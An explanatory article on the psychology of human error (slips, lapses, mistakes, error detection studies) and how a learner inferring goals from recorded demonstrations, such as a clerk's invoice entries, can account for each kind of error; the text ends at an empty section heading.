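# Slips, lapses and mistakes: how the psychology of human error helps interpret demonstrations

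## Slips, lapses, mistakes and learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded performance of a task from which a person or a machine is to learn how to do it. The demonstrator is the person who performs the task, and the learner is the person or machine that infers something from the performance. Apprentices learn this way, as do some robots and office software that records someone filling in a form and then fills in the next hundred. Demonstrators make errors, and the recording includes them, so the learner has to decide which of the recorded actions express what the demonstrator wanted. Psychologists who study human error, mostly with accidents in mind, draw a distinction directly relevant to that decision, between errors in which a person carries out a sound intention badly and errors in which a person carries out a faulty plan exactly as intended.

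Suppose a clerk enters supplier invoices in a web form while software records her screen, keyboard and mouse. For each invoice she types the amount, fills in a tax field, picks a category, attaches a scan and submits the form. In one afternoon she makes four errors. She types 1,520 where the invoice has 1,250. She submits another invoice without its scan. She files a bill for office cleaning under "Facilities", which was correct until January, when the company moved cleaning to "Contract services". In a field labelled "taxable amount", which is for the price before tax, she enters the total with tax because she tried to work out what the label meant and got it wrong.

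### Two questions about an error

The psychologist James Reason sorts errors by the intention behind them. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), he first excludes acts with no prior intention, which he regards as involuntary and not as errors. He then asks whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip or a lapse. A slip is an action that departs from a sound intention while the person is carrying it out. For example, a clerk means to type 1,250 but types 1,520. A lapse is a failure of memory while carrying out an intention, usually seen as a missing or repeated step. For example, the clerk means to attach a scan but forgets.

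In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan, rule or belief behind the action is wrong. For example, the clerk who chooses "Facilities" for the cleaning bill means to choose that category.

Reason phrases this question as whether the actions achieved their desired outcome. But outcomes are an unreliable guide because, as he notes, luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed. If someone in accounts quietly moves every cleaning bill that a clerk misfiles, the clerk's results are fine even though her rule is wrong. It is safer to ask whether the plan was adequate.

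The word "intention" is also ambiguous. Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, examines the psychologist Donald Norman's well-known definitions, in which a mistake comes from an inappropriate intention and a slip is an action other than the intended one. Massaiu objects that "intention" means different things in the two definitions. For slips it means the expected result of a step, but for mistakes it has to mean a whole plan, since a person whose ultimate goal is inappropriate is closer to a saboteur than to someone making a mistake. The simplest fix is to use "intention" for the action or plan the demonstrator meant to carry out, and "goal" for the end it serves. The clerk's goal of correct records and paid suppliers is sound in all four cases, but her intention is sound only for the amount and the scan. If she had knowingly skipped the scan to save time, that would be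 a violation rather than an error, although Massaiu finds this distinction far from clear-cut because people also break rules they have misunderstood or never learned.

Mistakes are harder to notice. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's explanation that people cannot always tell what the ideal plan would have been, so a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time and remain open to debate even after someone spots it. Comparing the paper invoice with the screen is enough to show that 1,520 is wrong, but noticing the problem with "Facilities" requires knowing about the change in January.

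Classifying an error as a slip, lapse or mistake does not judge the person who made it. Reason warns against treating error as incompetence, and adds that the best people can make the worst errors, partly because they try new techniques and have several jobs going at once.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Reason divides mistakes further, drawing on the work of Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) describes three levels at which people control their actions. He was thinking of operators in large automated plants, but the levels fit office work well enough.

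At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and carries it out in smooth, automatic patterns of movement, without conscious control, as the clerk does when she types. At the rule-based level, the situation is familiar, and the person follows a stored rule or procedure that combines such patterns. The clerk may have learned the rule from experience, from a colleague or from earlier problem solving, and she may never spell out the goal it serves. At the knowledge-based level, the situation is unfamiliar and the person has no rule for it. The person has to state a goal, think up plans and test them, either by trying them out or by working through a mental model of how the system behaves.

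Rasmussen concedes that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based behavior is not sharp and moves with training and attention. One way he tells them apart is that people can report the rules they follow but cannot describe how they control a skilled performance, which could still help a learner that can ask questions.

The same object on a screen can be used at any of the levels. His example is a flowmeter. An operator may track its reading continuously and correct any deviation. Or the reading may be a cue for a standard act, such as adjusting the flow when the valve is open and the needle is off. If the needle is still off after recalibration, the operator may begin to think about what is physically wrong, perhaps a leak. The clerk's tax field is similar. It is usually a cue to type a number, but if she stops to ask what "taxable amount" means, she has to reason about it and may reach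 the wrong answer. A month later that answer may well have become a rule she applies without thinking, so she may now be repeating the error at a different level from the one where it began.

Reason built these levels into his generic error-modelling system, an account of how errors arise that he published in 1990. A person starts at the skill-based level, carrying out routine actions and occasionally checking that all is well. Slips and lapses occur at this level, before the person has noticed any problem, often because a check came at the wrong moment or not at all. When a check does reveal a problem, the person looks for a familiar pattern and applies a stored rule of the form "if the situation is this, do that". If the rule works, the routine resumes. If no rule fits, the person looks for an analogy with a known case and, failing that, reasons from a mental model. Errors in choosing or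 applying rules are rule-based mistakes, and errors in reasoning without a rule are knowledge-based mistakes.

Rule-based mistakes take three forms in Reason's chapter. A person can misapply a good rule, like the family doctor who mistakes a child's meningitis for flu during a flu epidemic. A person can also apply a bad rule or fail to apply a good one. The clerk still files in the same way, but the filing rule, which was good until January, is now a bad one.

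Reason also gives four medical examples that run parallel to the clerk's afternoon.

| What the clerk did | Did it go as planned? | Was the plan adequate? | Kind of error | Reason's medical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed 1,520 for 1,250 | No | Yes | Slip | A physician writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 |
| Left out the scan | No | Yes | Lapse | A nurse delivers a dose late |
| Filed by the old rule | Yes | No | Rule-based mistake | A physician adjusts an antibiotic dose with the wrong formula |
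| Entered the total with tax | Yes | No | Knowledge-based mistake | A junior doctor does not know that kidney patients need an adjusted dose |

The scheme's categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. In *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, Bolton (2017) calls the distinctions among the scheme's types of slip fuzzy and blames Reason's informal descriptions, though he still finds the scheme useful. It does capture that errors follow patterns. Reason argues that when attention, memory or knowledge runs short, the mind defaults to whatever response is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. These patterns are a problem for any learner that treats errors as random noise.

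### Visible form and cause

Using the table requires knowing what the clerk was thinking, which the recording does not show. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel insisted on separating what an observer can see of an error from what caused it, and he borrowed two words from genetics for them. The phenotype of an error is its visible form, the way the behaviour departs from a plan of action. The genotype is its cause, and Reason's system is a theory of such causes.

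Bolton sets out Hollnagel's list of simple and complex forms of error. In the simple forms, which concern a single action, someone starts or finishes the action too early or too late, omits it, repeats it, jumps forward to a later action or back to an earlier one, or inserts an action that was not in the plan. The complex forms combine these. For instance, two adjacent actions in the wrong order are a reversal, and a stretch of some other task in the middle of this one is a "capture". Hollnagel's "capture" describes only what an observer can see, whereas Reason attributes a capture error to a stronger habit taking over from a similar intended sequence.

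The same form of error can have several causes. The clerk's missing scan is an omission in Hollnagel's terms, and Reason considers omissions the most frequent type of error because they can start at so many points. The clerk may think small invoices do not need a scan and so never have planned to attach one, in which case the omission is a mistake. She may have planned to attach it and forgotten. She may have left it out while a colleague was talking to her. In any of these cases, she may also have glanced over the form before submitting it and missed the gap. The record is the same in each case, with no scan attached before the click on the submit button.

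A single cause can also produce two of Hollnagel's forms. Reason describes how people misjudge their place in a task after an interruption. They skip a step if they believe they are further along than they are, and repeat one if they believe they are less far along.

The cleaning bill matters most here because its two most likely causes lead to opposite conclusions about what the clerk wanted. Perhaps nobody told her that the rule changed in January. Then "Facilities" is a rule-based mistake, and she will choose it again and defend the choice if asked. Or she may know the new rule and have chosen the old category out of long habit, without wanting it. Reason lists changes that require a departure from a well-established routine among the conditions that invite such intrusions of habit. A learner with only one recorded click cannot tell which cause produced it.

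Even the visible form of an error cannot be identified from behaviour alone. Massaiu points out that an action is an error only by comparison with a standard, and that the same action can be exemplary in one setting and a gross mistake in another. Using Hollnagel's list therefore requires the observer to know the correct plan already and compare the behaviour with it. An accident investigator usually has such a plan in the form of a written procedure. Someone learning from a demonstration often does not, because the demonstration is meant to teach it. Whether an action counts as an error also depends on whose standard is used. The mistyped amount fails by the clerk's own standard. The misfiled bill, if she has not heard of the change, passes by her standard but fails by the company's.

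### Three ways to learn from a recording

The harm from an unrecognised error depends partly on what the learner is meant to extract. Suppose the software has recorded 200 invoices. The scan is missing from 4 of them, and all 15 cleaning bills are under "Facilities".

In imitation learning the learner trains a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, to reproduce what the demonstrator did in similar situations. In the simplest version the policy copies frequencies. The probability it assigns to action *a* in situation *s* is

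π(*a* | *s*) = *N*(*s*, *a*) / *N*(*s*),

where *N*(*s*) is the number of times the situation occurs in the record and *N*(*s*, *a*) the number of times the demonstrator responded with *a*. If the 200 invoices count as one situation, a policy that draws its actions from these probabilities will leave out the scan 2% of the time. A policy that always takes the commonest action will never leave it out, so the lapse disappears without anyone having recognised it. The filing error does not disappear. It makes up 15 out of 15 cases, and either policy will reproduce it every time.

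Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal that best explains the demonstrator's actions, usually in the form of a reward function that scores outcomes. A rare error can distort this inference out of proportion to its frequency. A strict learner assumes that the clerk always picks the option she values most. She attached the scan on 196 occasions and left it off on 4, so each option must be at least as good as the other. The learner can fit both choices only with a reward function in which the scan makes no difference, unless it finds something that the 4 invoices have in common. If all 4 were for small sums, for example, it may infer a preference about small sums that she has never held. Practical methods usually allow for some random error, which reduces this problem. That allowance does not correct for the outdated rule, so the learner concludes that the clerk values having cleaning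 bills under "Facilities". The reward function is meant to be used in situations that nobody demonstrated, and the false value carries over to them.

Programming by demonstration turns a recorded performance of a task into a program that repeats it. As Hirzel (2022) describes in a survey of ways to program with little or no written code, the user does the task by hand with mouse and keyboard while the system records it. Ideally, the system then translates the raw events into more meaningful ones, so that a click at certain pixel coordinates becomes a click on a named button and a run of keystrokes becomes a piece of text. It must also generalise. A program that orders a taxi to one fixed address is of little use, so the system must identify the address as a variable, and it may have to add conditions and loops. Businesses already automate clerical work this way, under the name of robotic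 process automation.

Often there is only one recording, so there are no correct performances to outweigh an error. If the clerk forgot to attach the scan to the invoice she recorded, the program has no step for attaching scans. If she typed 1,520 when the invoice had 1,250, a system that looks for the source of the number finds no match and may store 1,520 as a constant for every supplier. Hirzel notes that even a flawless single demonstration is an ambiguous specification, and that automatic generalisation may miss what the user intended. Several systems therefore let the user adjust the program during or after recording, or ask for confirmation before certain actions when it runs. A confirmation prompt gives the clerk a fair chance of catching the missing scan, but she will still approve "Facilities" for the cleaning bill if she has not heard about January.

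## Diary and field studies of the errors people make and notice

A confirmation prompt can only catch errors that the clerk would recognise on a second look. Psychologists have learned which errors those are mainly by collecting examples. Some asked people to keep diaries of their absent-minded acts, and others watched office workers and recorded their errors. Reason's own interest began with an error at home, which *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of his memoir, retells. One afternoon in the early 1970s, Reason was about to spoon tea into a pot when his cat howled to be fed. He opened a tin of cat food and spooned some into the teapot. Reason did not think the error was random. He could do both tasks without thinking, the cat had caught his attention at the critical moment, and a teapot, like a cat's bowl, is something one puts things in.

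### How slips arise

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined roughly 1,000 slips and built a theory of action to explain them. Norman collected 200 of them himself, and the rest came from Reason's studies, official accident reports and published collections of pilots' errors.

The basic unit of the theory is the schema, an organised body of knowledge that can direct movement. An intention is the highest-level schema, which Norman calls the parent. When someone decides to drive home, the parent schema activates child schemas for parts of the trip, such as braking, keeping to the right speed and following the route, and these can activate children of their own. An active schema takes control of its part of the action only when the situation matches its trigger conditions well enough. Norman assumes that the more active a schema is, the less closely the situation has to match.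 A practised driver therefore only has to decide to go home, and can talk to a passenger while the child schemas control the driving.

Norman's example of how this fails is a trip to the fish shop. The route is almost the same as his route home, so he needs only one new schema, for the place where the two routes part. If that schema is not active enough when he reaches the turning, he follows the familiar route and arrives home without any fish. The clerk's task with the cleaning bills has the same structure. Since January, the correct sequence has been the old one with a different choice in the middle. If she knows the new rule, getting a bill right depends on whether that choice is active when she opens the category menu.

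Norman traces slips to three points in this process. Some arise while the person is forming the intention. For example, the person may specify the intended act too loosely and do something similar instead, which Norman calls a description error. One person threw a dirty T-shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room.

Other slips happen when a schema gains activation it should not have or loses activation it needs. In one capture error, a person who had recently played cards counted pages at a copying machine as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King". Something in view can also activate the wrong schema, just as a habit can. A man standing outside a visitor's room meant to phone the department secretary to tell her the room number, but dialled the room number instead of hers. He knew her number well because it had been his own for four years. When a schema loses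 activation, the person may skip a step, repeat one, or arrive in the bedroom without knowing why they went there.

The remaining slips are errors of triggering, in which an active schema takes control at the wrong moment or not at all. One person was thinking about a lunch appointment while typing a note to students about when they could meet. The person typed "can we eat", then changed "eat" to "meet".

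Norman uses "slip" more broadly than Reason does, to include the skipped steps and forgotten intentions that Reason calls lapses. He also includes mode errors, which fit the scheme awkwardly. A mode error is an action that suits the state the person believes the system is in, but not its real state. Norman's main examples come from text editors with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, anyone who tried to insert the word "edit" while the system was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. Norman observes that people who make such errors form and carry out their intentions properly, but they have misjudged the situation.

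That sounds very much like a mistake. *Errors in Human Performance* (Norman, 1980), a report written for the US Navy at about the same time as the article, lists misclassified situations as a source of mistakes. Whichever name is used, a learner that encounters a mode error has to work out what state the person thought the system was in.

### Which errors get into a collection

Norman gives no percentages for his classes of error because he believed they would mislead. Observers are selective about what they write down, it is sometimes hard to decide what counts as an error, and he had set out to sample every form of error, not to record every instance. He thought reliable frequencies would probably require videotaping long stretches of behaviour and searching the tapes carefully. He also reports that the psychologist Donald MacKay was more hopeful, arguing that everyday collections can support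 estimates if the missing cases are random with respect to whatever the researcher is analysing.

A diary contains only the errors that somebody noticed, so the missing errors almost certainly differ from the recorded ones in their mix of slips and mistakes. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes a 1962 hospital study in which an observer recorded 93 errors by nine nurses who were giving out medicines. Over a third of these were doses that a nurse never gave. The nurses noticed none of the 93, so diaries of their own errors would have included none of them. Scaled up to a year, the count came to about 51,000 errors, while staff had filed 36 reports.

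Alexander's own study has the opposite problem with slips. She went through 1,091 reports from a confidential system to which American pilots and others send accounts of unsafe incidents, and kept 245 that described an error by the crew and how someone detected it. Only 20% of the errors were slips, against 41% lapses and 39% mistakes. She thinks pilots usually catch their slips before anything worth reporting has happened. Where she could tell who caught the error, the person responsible had caught 14% of the slips, 26% of the lapses and 19% of the mistakes, differences that were not statistically significant. Air traffic controllers had caught more than half of each type. A slip that a pilot corrected within a second would never have reached the database, so these figures can't show whether people are better at noticing their own slips than their own mistakes.

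A recording of the clerk's screen avoids some of this selection because it includes the errors that nobody noticed and those she corrected at once. But the recording doesn't mark which actions were errors.

### How people notice an error

Norman reasons that people can stop a slip halfway only if their behaviour is monitored separately from the processes that select and carry out the act. The monitoring has to compare what the person intended with what is happening, which is hard because the two are usually described at different levels. For example, a driver who intends to go home moves the right hand down and the left hand up. To judge whether those movements suit the intention, the driver would have to work out that they turn the wheel, that the wheel turns the car to the right, and that home lies to the right. Norman concludes that people must monitor their actions at several levels at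 once, with a separate comparison at each.

An error can go unnoticed if the monitoring happens at the wrong level. Norman tells of a van driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the passenger-side mirror but asked him or her to adjust the window. The puzzled passenger asked what to do, and the driver repeated the request, several times over. Norman suggests that the driver's intention was vague, something like adjusting that thing on the right, and that the driver had already chosen the word "window" before any checking began. Checking whether the word came out properly would find nothing wrong.

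By the same reasoning, a person whose intention is wrong gets no warning from comparing the act with it. When the clerk who has not heard about January selects "Facilities", the cursor lands on the item she intended and the word she expects appears in the field, so nothing she could compare with her intention would reveal the error.

Yet people do sometimes discover their own mistakes, and Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, argue that Norman's account does not explain how. It assumes that people judge a result by a standard they already have in mind, and that this standard stays the same throughout. This works well for slips. With mistakes, Rizzo and colleagues suggest, seeing the result may remind people of the knowledge they then use to judge it. The clerk might see a colleague's bill under "Contract services" and only then remember an email about the change, which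 nothing in the task had reminded her of.

*Detection of Everyday Errors* (Sellen, 1994) reports a diary study that collected nearly 600 errors. According to Alexander, who describes an earlier account of the work, 75 people reported each error they made during the day and how they had realised it. Sellen found three main ways people detect errors. In action-based detection, the person notices something about the act itself. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a typist who knows she has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. In outcome-based detection, the person notices a result they did not expect, or one they have learned to look out for, such as last year's date on a letter written in January. The third way is through what Sellen calls a limiting function, where something stops the person from going further, such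 as a lock that will not open because they are using the wrong key.

In Alexander's account, people noticed 11.2% of the errors through the action, 39.5% through the outcome and 7.6% through a block. Another person had to point out 15.6%. The other 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen set apart because people discover them differently, often when something reminds them of what they had meant to do. Without the lapses, the outcome accounts for a little over half of the detected errors and the action for about 15%.

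Blavier and colleagues infer from these routes that people can notice a slip from either the act or its result, because a slip conflicts with their intention. They can notice a mistake only from its result, because the act matches what they intended. On this view, a correction in a recording that begins before any result appears is good evidence of a slip, while a later correction could follow either kind of error. Sellen's figures suggest that early corrections, though more informative, are less common in everyday life, but people may well forget to write down an error they fix in a moment. Typing experiments give a better idea of how quickly people react.

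Blavier and colleagues point out that people can sense that something has gone wrong without being able to identify it, and can identify an error without repairing it. So in a recording, the step that someone reverses may not be the step that was wrong. People may also believe they have reversed a step when they haven't. One of Norman's informants made an error while typing a line on a computer, thought of typing the character that deletes the line, and carried on without having typed it.

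Lapses are the hardest errors to see from outside. Norman notes that if a person forgets both the action and the intention, little remains to alert the person or an onlooker. When the clerk forgets the scan, there is no odd keystroke for her to notice, and the form submits normally.

### How often people notice, by type of error

To measure how often people detect their errors, researchers must also know which errors they miss. Researchers first managed this with statistics problems, where they knew the correct solution. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, had ten people think aloud while they solved two problems and told ten to check each step after finishing it. The solvers noticed 25 of the 56 errors they made while working, and about half of those they caught were computational. The instruction to check removed nine more errors. People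 most often realised something was wrong because a calculation had produced an extreme value.

In Allwood's later study of 16 people, which Alexander summarises, participants noticed 69% of their errors. They caught 87% of errors in carrying out a step, which Alexander treats as slips, but only 52% of errors in choosing a method of solution, which she treats as mistakes. Of the errors they caught, they noticed about three quarters of the execution errors suddenly, with a definite idea that they had done something wrong, but fewer than half of the method errors. More often they began with a vague suspicion about a strange result, and a few errors turned up in routine checks. They seemed to find it hard to detect steps they had left out altogether.

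In 1987 Rizzo, Bagnara and Visciola used the same three descriptions of how people notice errors in an experiment with a computer database. Sixteen people thought aloud as they searched for and combined items over four sessions. In one condition the complexity of the task varied between sessions, and in the other people looked for a different item each time within the same record. The participants made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them, or 86%. Alexander gives the breakdown below, in which some rows do not add up to exactly 100%.

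| Condition and kind of error | Sudden realisation | Suspicion about a result | Routine check | Not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying complexity: slips and lapses | 72% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Varying complexity: rule-based mistakes | 42% | 35% | 9% | 14% |
| Varying complexity: knowledge-based mistakes | 15% | 57% | 10% | 18% |
| Same record: slips and lapses | 82% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Same record: rule-based mistakes | 82% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
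| Same record: knowledge-based mistakes | 29% | 37% | 2% | 32% |

The table only partly supports the usual summary of this research, that people catch their slips and miss their mistakes. When complexity varied, people missed nearly the same share of each kind of error but noticed them in different ways. They tended to notice slips suddenly, and knowledge-based mistakes through being puzzled by a result. In the other condition, people missed many more of their knowledge-based mistakes, but they noticed rule-based mistakes as often and as suddenly as slips.

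That last result suggests that a learner should not treat every sudden correction as a sign of a slip. One possible explanation is that a database responds at once, so a person who applies the wrong rule to a search can quickly notice the mistake from the results. The clerk's web form gives no such response when she picks an outdated category. A prompt correction is therefore better evidence of a slip when the software would have been slow to expose a faulty plan.

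Detection rates were much higher in office work. Zapf and colleagues (1994), in *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design*, combined a field study of computer users with two word-processing experiments. People in the field detected 96.5% of their errors, more than people in the experiments did, and errors in complex tasks were harder to detect. The field figure is probably too high. An observer beside the clerk might know no more than she does about the January change, and a mistake they both missed would not be counted as an error at all.

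Zapf and colleagues also found that half of the errors could have been detected only by the users themselves, and that the computer helped to detect 22% at most. Errors in complex planning were the hardest for a computer to help with. A learner that sees only the screen and the keystrokes would probably be no better than the computer at detecting errors.

Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues (1993), in *Error handling in office work with computers*, observed 198 clerical employees in 18 German companies and analysed 1,155 of their errors. The employees spent about 10% of their computer time dealing with errors. Although most of the work was routine, they needed help with more than 11% of the errors, from a colleague, an advisory service, a manual or the software's own help and menus. Both the handling time and the amount of help differed between classes of error, so both could serve as signatures,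 meaning observable features of a recording that make one kind of error a more likely explanation than another.

Experienced demonstrators make errors too. Prümper, Zapf and colleagues (1992), in *Some Surprising Differences Between Novice and Expert Errors in Computerized Office Work*, observed 174 clerical workers and found that experts made no fewer errors than novices, except for errors due to missing knowledge, though they dealt with their errors faster. Norman suspected in his 1980 report that slips become more likely with skill, which fits his theory, since a skilled person performs more of an action without attention. An expert's recording may therefore contain as many errors as a beginner's, but with fewer caused by missing knowledge and with shorter visible corrections.

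These workers were all doing their ordinary jobs, not demonstrating a task to a learner. Someone who knows that a recording will serve as a model may slow down and check more. That would probably remove more slips than mistakes, because the clerk would not catch her mistake by checking her work against an outdated rule.

### How far to trust the labels

Each of these rates depends on someone sorting the errors correctly. Norman thought that most slips have several causes, and he often noted that an example could belong in another class. Bellowing "Come in" at a ringing telephone may be a mode error, a description error or a capture error. Reason's cat food example could also fit several classes. In the 1980 report, Norman says that errors in modern, complex systems do not fall into unique classes.

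The broad division into slips, lapses and mistakes is easier to apply than Norman's subclasses, but Hollnagel's distinction between an error's visible form and its cause still applies. In Alexander's sample, 88 errors led an aircraft to deviate from its altitude. She classed 17 as slips, 42 as lapses and 29 as mistakes. One captain understood that he should descend to 8,000 feet but entered 3,000. Another meant to level off at 10,000 feet but forgot when his first officer's actions distracted him.

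The circumstances before an error can help identify its type. Interruptions, for instance by a flight attendant, contributed to 20 of the lapses in Alexander's study and to none of the slips. Equipment trouble and time pressure contributed to both. This suggests that if a scan is missing from the clerk's recording just after a chat message or a switch to another window, the omission is more likely to be a lapse than a considered choice. The evidence is somewhat circular, though, because a coder who reads that a pilot was interrupted and then missed a step may call the error a lapse because of the interruption.

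Researchers have usually guarded against such judgements by having two people classify each error. In the German office study, Brodbeck and colleagues analysed only errors that two independent raters had put in the same class. This makes the labels more dependable but does not show how often raters disagree, because the analysis would have excluded any error they disagreed about. Alexander and a second researcher coded her incidents independently and settled differences by discussion.

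Two coders might classify some of Alexander's own examples differently. One captain landed very hard because he was waiting for altitude callouts and did not realise that the automatic system omits them when the aircraft descends too fast. Alexander calls this mistake rule-based. Another captain broke off a landing and flew too fast because he did not know that the automatic throttle had disconnected, and she calls that mistake knowledge-based. Neither captain understood how the automation behaves. Slips are easier to tell from mistakes here than the two kinds of mistake are to tell from each other, and the distinction between slips and mistakes is the one that matters for deciding whether an action expressed the person's intention.

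A more basic objection is that people assign these labels after the event, when they know how things turned out. Two raters who both know the outcome can agree and still both be wrong about what the person was thinking. Alexander quotes a definition that includes this hindsight, in which the safety researcher David Woods and colleagues describe an error as performance so plainly flawed in retrospect that the person should have seen it as flawed at the time. Asking the person may not help. Alexander warns that retrospective reports are rarely accurate in every detail, and if Rizzo and colleagues are right that a result can bring to mind the standard used to judge it, people may sincerely remember having meant something that occurred to them only afterwards.

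Norman shortened the delay by analysing only slips that the person or an observer had written down immediately, if possible with a note of what the person had been thinking and how the slip came to light. Some errors can also be classified without knowing their outcome, because the person rejects the act before completing it. One of his informants, for example, was about to pour tea into an opened can of tomatoes beside the cup, but stopped.

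This reply works best for slips that people catch early. It is much weaker for errors that people notice from their results, and nearly all mistakes are of this kind. If someone tells the clerk about the January change and then asks which category she meant to choose, "Contract services" is the natural answer whether or not she had it in mind. It would be better to ask her, before anyone mentions the change, where cleaning bills go.

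## What each kind of error should change in the learner's inference

The learner could ask the clerk where cleaning bills go, which would help it distinguish what she believes from what she clicked. If it cannot ask, it has to infer her goal and beliefs from the click, which requires a model of how a goal becomes a recorded action and where that process can go wrong.

### From goal to action

The simplest useful account is a chain. The clerk has a goal, such as keeping the records correct, and beliefs about her situation, such as which category cleaning bills belong in. The goal and the beliefs lead her to an intention, and the intention leads to an action. For any goal the learner considers, the probability of the recorded action is then

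P(*a* | *g*, *s*) = Σ P(*b* | *s*) × P(*i* | *g*, *b*, *s*) × P(*a* | *i*, *s*).

Here *a* is the recorded action, *g* is the goal, and *s* is the situation, meaning what was on the screen and what had just happened. The letter *b* stands for a possible set of beliefs and *i* for a possible intention, and Σ means the learner sums the product over every combination of the two. P(*b* | *s*) is the probability that a person in that situation holds those beliefs. P(*i* | *g*, *b*, *s*) is the probability that someone with that goal and those beliefs forms that intention. P(*a* | *i*, *s*) is the probability that someone with that intention performs the recorded action.

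Each product in the sum corresponds to one possible explanation of the click. In one, the clerk has not heard about the January rule change, intends "Facilities" and clicks it. In another, she knows the new rule and intends "Contract services", but clicks "Facilities" out of habit. To compare goals, the learner adds up the products for each goal and multiplies the total by P(*g*), its prior probability for that goal. It can also compare the individual products to find which kind of error, if any, best explains the click.

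The formula is a considerable simplification. It assumes that the clerk's beliefs do not depend on her goal, and that her goal affects her actions only through her intentions.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, built a model of this general kind, and it matched people's guesses about an agent's goal better than a model with random action noise alone. Their simulated agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can leave behind a key it will need. It occasionally carries out an action other than the one it planned. It can also pursue a garbled version of its goal for a while, like someone spelling a word with lettered blocks who has a misspelling in mind. But because the agent and the observer share one model of the environment, this approach can't represent a clerk whose filing rule is out of date, whereas the factor P(*b*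 | *s*) can.

Some tasks need another link at the end, from the chosen action to its outcome, because a person can choose the right action and fail at it. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, studied a robot that helps a person with a shopping task without knowing what is on her list. Neither the robot nor the person can pick up every item, so the model separates the action a person chooses from whether it succeeds, and treats the chance of success as the person's capability. Someone who drops an object did not intend to drop it, and a robot that ignores this may misjudge what she wants. Similarly, the clerk might click the button to attach a scan and have the upload fail. If the recording shows only the submitted form, the failed upload looks the same as forgetting to attach the scan.

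### Evidence left by slips and lapses

In a slip, a person does something other than what they intended. Suppose the learner knows that an action was a slip. If every wrong action were equally likely whatever the person had intended, P(*a* | *i*, *s*) would be the same for every intention the learner was still considering. It would cancel out, and the learner would know no more about the person's goal or method than before.

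Real slips differ in how much they reveal about the intended action. If a clerk types 1,520 instead of 1,250, the wrong number is a good clue to the right one because it has the same digits. In what Norman calls description errors, people also tend to act on an object similar to the intended one. A slip can therefore help the learner recover the intended action, even though it doesn't show what anyone should do. A capture error is more misleading because the action makes sense as a step in a different task.

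Some acts have no intention behind them. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. They ask whether a learner can infer anything about the pilot's values from the blow. If a program labels the actions in the video, its labels will settle that question without anyone having thought about it. Reason's scheme doesn't count involuntary acts even as errors, which suggests that a learner should not treat the blow as evidence about the pilot's goals.

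A missing step is evidence that the step is unnecessary, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often people forget necessary steps and how often they add unnecessary ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a person forgets a necessary step 4% of the time and adds an unnecessary one 0.5% of the time. Seeing the step once then favours its being necessary by 192 to 1 (0.96 divided by 0.005), while not seeing it once favours its being unnecessary by about 25 to 1 (0.995 divided by 0.04). If the learner starts with even odds and sees one recording with the step and one without, the odds are still nearly 8 to 1 that the step is necessary.

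So a missing step is weaker evidence than a present one, as long as people forget steps more often than they add them. With these numbers, a single absence is still substantial evidence, but it becomes weak when forgetting was likely. If an interruption raises the chance of forgetting to 30%, the absence favors the step being unnecessary by only about 3 to 1. If the learner knows that the person forgot the step, its absence is no evidence that the step is unnecessary.

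Lapses can also add steps to a recording. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who keeps forgetting her login passwords and has to reset them. A learner that watches her keystrokes might infer that she intends to reset her passwords repeatedly. Each reset is deliberate and competent, but it serves her goal only because she forgot the password. A program based on her recording should reset a password only if the login fails.

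### Evidence left by mistakes

When a person makes a mistake, her action is still good evidence of what she meant to do. Inferring her goal from that intention is harder, because it depends on what she believed.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who goes to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed will look for another reason for the trip and may decide that she wanted a walk, while one that allows for her not knowing can infer that she wanted a drink.

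The clerk's rule-based mistake works the same way. A learner that knows about the January change, and assumes that she does too, will conclude that she prefers to file cleaning bills under "Facilities" regardless of the company's rules. If the learner allows for an outdated belief, it can conclude from the same clicks that she is trying to file correctly. A learner that also doesn't know about the change will get her goal right but copy her wrong method. A rule-based mistake is therefore still evidence of the goal for any learner that allows for false beliefs, but how well it shows the right method depends on how well the demonstrator knows the rules.

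A knowledge-based mistake also shows what the false belief is. When the clerk enters the total with tax as the "taxable amount", the figure matches the total to the penny, and few other beliefs would have produced it. The learner can use that belief to predict where else the clerk might go wrong, such as on another form with the same label. But it should be careful about assuming that the belief will last, since the clerk was working the answer out as she went along and may reach a different one next time.

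The same action can result from a mistake, a slip or a sound choice. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. She may believe that it works, in which case she wants to be cured. She may have picked up the wrong pill, in which case the learner can infer little from her choice about what she wants. Or she may be taking it for its side effects and have made no error. A learner that settles on one of these explanations too early will be confident and possibly wrong about her preferences.

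The chain sometimes divides errors differently than Reason does. He lists misidentifications among slips and lapses, and his example in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* is a train driver who sees a red signal as green because it has always been green at that point. In the chain, the fault is in the driver's belief, because the driver means to keep going and does so. Mode errors are also faults of belief. The learner needs to know where the chain broke, whatever the error is called. The driver's action is good evidence of what to do at a green signal, if the learner pairs it with the signal the driver believed was there.

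### What to keep, drop or repair

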